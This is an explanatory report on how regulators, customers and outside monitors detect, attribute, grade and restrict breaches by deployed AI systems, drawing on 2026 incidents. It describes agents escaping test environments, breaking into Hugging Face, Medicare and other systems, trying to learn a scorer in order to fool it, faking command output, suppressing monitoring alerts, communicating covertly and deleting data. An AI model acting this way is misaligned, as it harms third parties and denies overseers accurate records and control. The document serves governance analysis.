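# Monitoring and enforcement by outside parties after a deployed AI system breaches its terms

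## Deployment terms, the parties to them, and what counts as a breach

An AI system's deployment terms are the conditions under which a company may offer or use it. A statute may forbid some uses, a regulator may attach duties to a permit, a contract may limit what the customer does with the system, and the company that built it may have publicly promised certain safeguards. When a deployed system breaks one of these terms, its maker can usually repair it or switch it off. If the maker does too little, who outside the company can act, and how, depends on where the term came from, who broke it and what an outsider can prove.

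A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Suppose a provider licenses one to businesses under terms that allow it to contact only internet addresses on an approved list. The agent runs one million sessions a month across all customers, and somebody notices that in some of them it connected to addresses off the list. Even if this happens in only one session in 100,000, that makes ten sessions a month. Nobody can tell from the count alone who was at fault or who has a right to complain.

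### Who is outside whom

The provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or in its own work, such as a bank whose programmers use the coding agent. The model often runs on machines rented from a compute provider, which may know little about what the agent does but can shut the machines off. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the others. An external monitor is a person or body outside the monitored company that checks its compliance and reports on it, usually without the power to give orders.

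Whether each of these parties counts as external depends on whose conduct is in question. The bank is outside the provider and can hold it to the contract, but if the bank's own staff loosened the address list, the bank is the suspect and its logs are not independent evidence. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are not part of OpenAI, but they work there by agreement with it, and they would not see what a bank did with the product.

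Legal definitions may also make it harder for an enforcer to identify the responsible company. Under *Article 3* of the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that builds a product on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider too, although in ordinary speech it deploys the model. Under *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still hand over documentation and technical access unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

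### Where the terms come from

Legislation has the widest reach, because people who never signed anything can invoke it. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, will enforce the ban, and individuals and organisations can complain to them or go straight to court. A permit is narrower because it sets conditions for one holder, and the authority that granted it can suspend or revoke it.

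An outsider cannot rely on a legal duty until it applies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025 and have faced possible fines since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. These later rules include the deployer's duties in *Article 26* of the European Commission's text, such as following the provider's instructions, keeping logs for at least six months and suspending a system that appears to present a risk. Our bank has none of these duties under the Act today. It may not have them later either, because ordinary programming does not obviously belong to any of the high-risk areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.

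Elsewhere there is less law to invoke. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions it records are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds. The study is a working paper and excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

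Legislators can attach a legal duty to an AI model, its uses or the company behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the company. They mainly object that model-based rules need a measurable trigger, in practice the amount of computation used in training, and that this trigger goes out of date. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. The choice also affects what an enforcer must do to prove a breach. Under a model-based rule, the enforcer must first show that the model, perhaps after several updates, is covered. If the trigger is a company's annual spending on AI research, one of the options the paper mentions, the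 enforcer can establish coverage from the company's accounts. A statute aimed at large developers does not cover the bank, however, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other law has to deal with harmful uses.

Orders and binding commitments address one company by name. A binding commitment is a promise that a company offers and an authority makes legally enforceable. The European Commission made such a commitment by Meta binding on 30 November 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, and Meta has four months to reduce that to two. Anyone can count clicks, so this limit is easier to check than the general duty to make reporting easy, which lawyers can dispute for years.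 *Article 93* in the Commission's edition of the AI Act allows the same arrangement for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the EU market.

Contracts and usage policies (the rules of use that a provider sets for its customers) are for the parties to enforce. In the coding-agent case, the address list is a contract term, so the bank and the provider can enforce it against each other. The owner of a website that the agent visited without permission is not a party and has to rely on some other law, as Amazon did when it sued the AI company Perplexity. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes that case as being about AI agents that entered Amazon's store disguised as human users.

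A large enough customer can act almost like a regulator. Branch, an advocate at the campaign group Public Citizen, argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that US government agencies could suspend Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced sexualised images of women and children. On his reading of the federal purchasing rules, this requires no new legislation or finding of wrongdoing, because a suspension is temporary and is not a punishment. But the right to suspend has little effect if the customer would rather keep the product, and Branch himself reports that the agencies kept using Grok and that the Defense Secretary announced it would enter the department's networks.

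Voluntary pledges are the weakest source of deployment terms. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match a promise by its competitor Anthropic to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four organisations OpenAI chose but judges that its scheme falls short of that pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as granting access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use. It also reports that OpenAI linked the scheme to a different promise, the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. If OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz argues, outsiders have no obvious remedy.

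Still, a pledge can acquire legal weight indirectly, through the setting of fines or through the law on misleading business practices. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, reports that most of the relevant providers have signed its voluntary code of practice for advanced models. *Article 101* of the European Commission's text requires it to take commitments under such codes into account when it sets a fine. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two claims, one of which is that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. OpenAI replied, according to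 the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet. If the state wins on this claim, companies could promise less as a result, since it is harder to prove that a company made a false statement if it has said nothing specific about its safeguards.

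### Four kinds of breach

A breach is conduct by a provider, a deployer or the system that falls outside the deployment terms. In the coding-agent case, a session could have gone wrong in four different ways.

The provider may be at fault because it promised customers a filter that blocks addresses that aren't on the list, but shipped the agent with the filter switched off.

The deployer can also be the party in breach, for example when programmers at the bank add a file-sharing site to the filter's list of allowed sites because it saves them time. The provider may still be responsible in such cases. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside the intended purpose that could have been expected from ordinary human behaviour. If any programmer can edit the filter in a minute, it is fair to ask why the provider built it that way.

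In the third case, the filter is on and the list is correct, but the agent still gets past them, for instance by sending its request through an approved address that forwards traffic elsewhere. Nobody can fine or sue software, so one of the companies ends up legally responsible for this kind of breach. It needs separate treatment because the evidence and the remedy are different. No employee decided to break the terms, so new instructions to staff won't help, and someone has to change the model or the safeguards around it. The company may also be unaware of the breach. The California complaint cites an October 2026 report in which, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

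The last case is an unapproved later change. For example, the agent passes its checks in March, and in June the provider replaces the underlying model or the bank trains it further on its own code. Under the European Commission's text, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that under the Commission's guidelines not everyone who modifies a model becomes its provider, and that neither the guidelines nor the Act settles who must keep a modified model compliant when the modifier does not. If a bank retrains the agent lightly, it could therefore be unclear who is responsible for compliance.

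A single session can involve more than one of these, as when an update weakens the filter and the agent then gets around it. None of them has to cause harm. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" means death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law. An agent that fetches a harmless file from an address that isn't on the list has breached its terms, but this is far from a serious incident, so a duty to report serious incidents will not reveal the breach.

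Suppose a regulator orders the provider to block all traffic off the list by 1 March, and in April the agent gets out again. Enforcers treat this as worse than the first breach, even if the sessions look identical. After the first breach, the provider could dispute what the term required or plead that it did not know of the fault. It has little room to do so after an order that names the company, the measure and the date. If a binding commitment ended the first case, the company has also already benefited from its promise, because the authority declared in return that it had no further grounds for action. The AI Act reflects this only in part. In the European Commission's text of Article 101, failure to carry out a requested measure is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove the original infringement again. But the maximum fine is the same as for a first infringement,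 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore treat the second breach more severely only through how it weighs the gravity and duration of the case.

### From breach to restoration

The response to a breach has six steps, though they often overlap and a restriction may have to come before the proof is complete:

1. Establish that the breach happened, how often and through whom.
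2. Restrict the system, for example by cutting the agent off from the internet.
3. Sanction the company responsible.
4. Monitor it while it corrects the fault.
5. Verify that the correction works.
6. Restore normal use.

Other industries have decades of practice with all six steps, and proposals for AI draw freely on that practice. Four questions determine whether aviation, nuclear power, banking, export control or consumer protection offers a usable model for a given step.

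1. Can an outsider observe the breach? The coding agent's connections leave network records, so here the prospects are fair, provided that somebody keeps the records and the agent cannot tamper with them. A term such as "the agent shall not deceive its user" leaves no comparable trace.

2. Can the authority reverse the restriction if it turns out to be mistaken? A provider that runs the agent on its own servers can suspend it tonight and bring it back next week, at some cost to customers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, the trouble comes earlier: no restriction reaches the copies. An aviation authority can ground a fleet partly because airliners are few and hard to hide.

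3. Can a monitor get adequate access? For the address list, logs and the filter's settings may be enough. To find out why the agent went around the filter, a monitor probably needs the model itself and the training data. *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. A monitor with no such legal backing sees what the company agrees to show.

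4. Is the heaviest sanction credible? California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court applied that rate to the coding agent and counted every stray session, ten sessions a month would cost the provider $25,000, which a large company would hardly notice. A complete ban would hurt far more, but the provider may reasonably doubt that a government whose own departments run on the agent would ever impose one.

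## Establishing that a breach happened and how serious it was

In the coding-agent example, somebody noticed that the agent was connecting to addresses that weren't on its list. But in 2026, several real breaches went unnoticed for weeks or months, both by the company whose agents committed them and by the organisations whose systems the agents entered. Before a regulator or customer can respond, someone has to find the breach, work out whose fault it was and decide how bad it was. The company under suspicion usually holds most of the evidence.

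### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to the public, and an internal research model that it never meant to release, could break into software. Both ran as agents in a closed test environment, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. The agents got out onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories.

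Hugging Face noticed the breach first and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity inside its network, and on 20 July its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

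OpenAI could have known earlier. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team saw agents reach the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

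OpenAI then let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reconstruct what the agents had done. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate when they should have had no contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

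METR and Redwood also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had at first described the models as looking for the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar account when it covered Hugging Face's post-mortem. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the actual motive by itself, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

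OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model behind roughly 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their first batch held only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the broader set on their third visit, although the original plan was for a single two-day visit.

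The investigators' remit did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were any good. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The records were also flawed, because in at least 7 percent of the transcripts an agent had faked the output of a command. Every fake they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. There was too much text for anyone to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

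The figures for scale still look solid. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant traffic. Its claims that something did not happen deserve less confidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. METR itself wants outside experts to have more access than it got here. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it thinks they should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

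### Searching old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started on 23 July with 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

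In the quick search, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

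Closer study also made the known incidents look worse. In July Anthropic reported that a model had reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's data. In a later assessment, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. METR has an agreement to investigate with wider access than it had at OpenAI, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its findings do not appear to be public yet. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* shows that this was a separate study.

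Australia waited longer to be notified. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. The agency's staff read the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

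The notice came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI had done this with Hugging Face, which it told on the day it made the connection.

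### Who finds a breach, and what they miss

Company logs hold the most detail, but somebody has to read them and draw the right conclusion, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June. OpenAI estimated that its own review involved about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Automated monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the company's most worrying incident because it treated the model's written claim to be in a simulation as true.

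Injured third parties have good reason to report a breach, but they often don't know that they have been injured. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the Australian inquiry will also examine why the country's security agencies missed it. But victims sometimes disclose what a company has not. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Philadelphia's police revealed in a press release that a Claude model had sent them a false tip in a murder case.

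Whistleblowers can tell an enforcer who knew what and when, but only if an employee has noticed the breach. A team at OpenAI had seen agents on the open internet in late May, so an employee with a safe route to a regulator could have reported this about six weeks before the intrusion.

Mandatory reporting requires a company to disclose an incident, but only if the company has found it and it meets the legal threshold. The Medicare incident, which Services Australia rated "low" in impact, might well not have met that threshold. Voluntary disclosure may miss more incidents. OpenAI made 27 public, but California alleges in its suit that there were over 80. Australia is considering mandatory reporting for AI-related cyber incidents. In October, according to The Insider, the US administration told AI companies to notify anyone their models had affected.

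Outside researchers can find traces of breaches on the public internet, but they have trouble linking them to a company. For instance, Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents it could only presume were OpenAI's. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. This count includes only cases that became known, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

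### What this means for products on the market

The intrusions at Hugging Face, in Anthropic's tests and at the Medicare portal all arose during testing, training or internal use, not in a product that a customer was running, so they do not provide a breach rate for commercial deployments. Intrusions occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but in those runs Anthropic had told Claude to attack something and had left off its product safeguards. Neither condition applies to the bank's coding agent.

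So far, the claims that product safeguards would have blocked or detected such breaches come largely from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI says the guardrails on its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. METR thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to test this.

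Some of the lessons carry over to deployed systems. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product as well as a test subject, and a customer that misconfigures its safeguards could remove the same layer of protection that was missing here. Finding the breach may also be harder, since the bank may hold the only full record of what its agent did. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* similarly argues that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

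### Deciding whose fault it was

A deployed agent may combine one firm's model with another's tools, a third's filter and rented machines. To attribute a breach, an investigator can go through these components one at a time and ask who controlled each one and whether the breach would still have happened if that component had worked as promised.

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments built by one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed.

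The models also contributed, and Anthropic tested how much by restarting them from points in the middle of the transcripts with edited evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 carried on when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. An enforcer could reasonably hold the partner responsible for the open connection and still require Anthropic to correct the model.

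Responsibility for the connection is less clear. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, says that neither knew, and accepts that both could have checked. Irregular has been running its own investigation, so this is mainly one party's account. Still, Anthropic chose to run powerful models without their usual safeguards, which gave it a strong reason to verify the isolation itself.

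In the Hugging Face case, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software made by another company, JFrog. The test's outside designers had also included many tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted means, which pushed agents towards cheating. But OpenAI hosted the software and was the only party that could have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, so JFrog's flaw can explain the escape but does not excuse OpenAI's failure to act on the alert.

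Investigators finally tied the intrusion to OpenAI by matching records that two companies had kept separately. For a commercial agent, the provider, the deployer and the hosting company should therefore each keep their own logs and record which model version and settings were running. If one company holds all the records, an investigator has nothing to compare its account with.

### Grading how serious it was

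How serious a breach is depends mainly on the harm done, the harm risked, how long the breach lasted, whether it was repeated, whether anyone concealed it and whether the company reported itself.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Loss of credentials and four private code repositories | Theft of credentials and user data; deletion of records; malicious software on 15 systems | Access to aggregate statistics and file names; no sign of access to patient records |
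| Harm risked | High: administrator-level control of a cluster | High: access to several companies' live systems | Moderate: the server carried out the agent's instructions without a password |
| Duration | Three days, after warning signs from late May | About 10 to 34 hours a run; the oldest unnoticed from January to August | Apparently brief; on record at OpenAI by 12 August |
| Repetition | About 700 agents; earlier escapes in May and June | Seven runs, four incidents | Non-public data on more than one Australian government site |
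| Concealment | Agents practised faking their records | None, according to Anthropic | No report of any |
| Self-report | Same day as OpenAI made the link, but after the victim's own announcement | Three days after discovery for the first three | At least 29 days after discovery |

One workable method is to rate the harm done and the harm risked separately from 1 to 5 and start from the higher score. The assessor then adds a point each for continuing after a warning, repetition, and concealment, and subtracts one for a prompt and full self-report. On this scale, the Medicare incident might score 1 for harm done and 2 for harm risked. Repetition at other government sites would raise the score to 3, with no deduction because the notice was late. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the assessor has to give reasons when applying them.

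Rating harm done and harm risked separately also makes sense of what Australian ministers said. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor", referring to the damage, while the prime minister calls the situation "obviously unacceptable", referring to an agent that had got around a refusal.

Enforcers should treat concealment by an agent differently from concealment by a company. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the investigating team, wrote in a summary of its report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they put a lot of work into faking records. An agent's tampering is a reason to distrust the logs and demand changes to the model, while managers hiding a breach calls for a heavier penalty. Before giving a company credit for self-reporting, an enforcer should also ask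 what it did to look for breaches, since a company that never searches its records has nothing to report.

### How much proof is enough

A heavier response should require stronger proof. Let *p* be the probability that the breach happened as alleged, *B* the benefit of acting if it did, and *L* the loss from acting if it did not. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

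Suppose that cutting the coding agent off from the internet overnight would cost customers $50,000 if the suspected breach did not happen and prevent $950,000 of damage if it did. A 5 percent probability of a breach is then enough to justify the cutoff. Withdrawing the product for good might cost $9 million if there was no breach and, with the internet connection already off, prevent only another $1 million of damage if there was. Withdrawal would therefore require a 90 percent probability of a breach.

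The facts an authority must prove also depend on the measure it wants to take. To justify a short pause, it needs signs that something is wrong, and the alert of 27 June would have been enough. To order that the agents stay offline, it needs better evidence of where the activity comes from, such as the credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face matched on 20 July. To impose a fine, it must also show which company broke which duty, usually at least on the balance of probabilities.

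A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and often proof of intent or recklessness. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian taskforce will consider whether OpenAI committed an offence. OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend, which would make intent hard to prove unless records show that staff knew of the risk and let the agents continue.

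A rising standard of proof could benefit a provider that keeps poor records. If the provider had a duty to keep the coding agent's logs and cannot produce them, the authority should be free to infer that the logs would have counted against the provider, at least when it decides on a restriction or a fine.

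## Restricting the system before fault is decided

Harm usually happens much faster than an investigation can be completed. In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. In October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it must send X a provisional view and consider the company's reply before making a final decision. If everyone had waited for that decision before restricting Grok, the people in the images would have gone unprotected for at least nine months.

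Software can do damage in minutes. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The paper also describes how AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused COVID-19 vaccine trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine was the cause. Similarly, an interim measure temporarily restricts an AI system before the breach is finally established, without deciding who is to blame.

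### From blocking one user to switching the system off

O'Brien and his co-authors, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, call these restrictions "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups: restrictions on users, frequency of use, capabilities and kinds of use, and shutdown. They took much of the list from an appendix to an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues and turned it into a scheme for responding to incidents, in which a developer can combine restrictions to suit the threat.

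The narrowest restriction blocks particular users. Suppose eight of the coding agent's ten stray sessions a month come from one bank, which runs 20,000 of the million sessions. Suspending the bank's account would end 80 percent of the known breaches and interrupt only 2 percent of use. This helps if the bank's programmers loosened the address list, but not if the agent has learned to get around it. The provider can also limit the service to customers on an approved list, which is useful when nobody knows yet which users are the problem.

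A limit on the rate of use suits harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. It is a poor fit for the coding agent, because if the provider halved the number of sessions, it could still expect five stray sessions a month, and customers would get half as much work from the agent.

Removing a tool is more direct. Every stray session needs an internet connection, so the provider can cut the agent off and let it go on editing code. The cutoff would have to be complete, because a stricter list of approved sites would not stop an agent that reaches forbidden sites through an approved one. In the meantime, programmers would have to download software packages themselves. For other breaches, the provider could filter the model's outputs or stop customers from training it further.

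Barring a use leaves the system intact but forbids it in certain settings. The bank might have to keep the agent away from its live payment systems but could still use it on test code. The provider can enforce this only if it knows who its customers are and what they do with the product.

Returning to an earlier version makes sense when the breach began with an update. If the agent kept to the list in March but not after the June update, the provider can restore the March version while it investigates. This is possible only if the provider has kept that version in working order, and the older model may have the same fault.

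Shutdown can mean taking the product off the market, cutting power to the machines or destroying the model. O'Brien and his co-authors also include a ban on redeployment until an independent reviewer approves it. A shutdown would be hard to justify over ten harmless file downloads a month, but much easier if the agent had altered its own logs, because nobody could then tell whether a narrower restriction was working.

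For the coding agent, a sensible first step is to cut internet access for every customer overnight. In the earlier calculation, even a 5 percent probability of a breach was enough to justify this. The provider can then restore access customer by customer as it learns from the records where the fault lies. This disrupts more customers on the first night than a narrower restriction would, but nobody has to guess the cause.

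### Deciding in advance who can act

O'Brien and his co-authors adapted their procedure from a US government guide to computer security incidents. It has four stages:

1. Preparation: the developer works out the likely threats, sets thresholds for action, names the people who may decide and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. Monitoring and analysis: it gathers data on the deployed model and separates real incidents from false alarms.
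3. Execution: it contains the incident, works on the cause, and alerts authorities and customers.
4. Recovery and follow-up: it tests the repair, decides whether to restore service and reviews why it missed the problem.

One invented scenario shows why the preparation matters. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions. This exceeds an automatic limit of 3 percent, which suspends the service for all but a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security staff have concluded that someone is hijacking customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan lets the team leader shut the model down without asking. The staff discover only afterwards that the model itself was hijacking the requests, and they then keep its earlier versions offline until they have checked those too.

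A threshold agreed beforehand would have left less to the judgement of the OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert.

Two weeks after *Deployment corrections* came out, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared leading AI companies' voluntary commitments from that July with established security practice in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They found that future commitments or laws still had to cover several areas, including monitoring and incident response after deployment. Since then, companies and governments have used several of the restrictions, though not necessarily because of either paper. xAI and X restricted Grok by user, by type of image and by country, and EU law now provides for removing systems from the market. It is harder for outsiders to see whether developers have done the preparation, such as agreeing fallbacks with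 their customers.

### Interim measures in the EU

Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model before it opens the proceedings that can lead to a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before the provider has had a full chance to rebut it.

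If both conditions hold, the Commission can keep the model off the market. The article presents this as one example of an interim measure, so the Commission could presumably order something narrower, such as switching off a feature.

The Commission cannot use this power just because a system is dangerous. If the power had existed when the Grok images spread in January 2026, the Commission would still have needed signs that xAI was infringing the AI Act. The Act's ban on systems that generate such images took effect only on 2 December. The power also covers only model providers, so the Commission could not use it against a bank that had misconfigured its coding agent.

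A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Article 5 sets no minimum response time for interim measures and no date on which they lapse. The general principle of proportionality in EU law should restrain the Commission, but a provider whose model is off the market would want firmer limits. The regulation dates from July 2026, and it isn't clear whether the Commission has used the power yet. So it remains uncertain how much evidence about a model's behaviour amounts to a prima facie case.

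### Grok in January 2026

Over 24 hours in late December 2025, Grok's image generator produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to an analysis that Bloomberg reported and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites. Users typically uploaded an ordinary photograph of a woman, sometimes of a child, and asked Grok to change the clothes.

xAI's first restriction applied to users. On 9 January, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes, Grok began telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Anyone who paid could carry on, and the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. X went further in mid-January. It blocked edited images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of that kind only in places where they were illegal.

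California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sent xAI a cease and desist letter. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) sets out the demands of 16 January: xAI was to stop creating or publishing sexually explicit images of people who had not consented or were minors, stop helping others to do so, and stop any involvement in sexual images of children. It had five days to confirm what steps it was taking. Such a letter lets the company choose how to comply, and the prosecutor has to go to court if the company ignores it. Bonta acknowledged in the letter that xAI had already taken some steps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

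Other attorneys general asked for a more specific plan. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they wanted to know how xAI would remove the capability, delete the existing images, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content.

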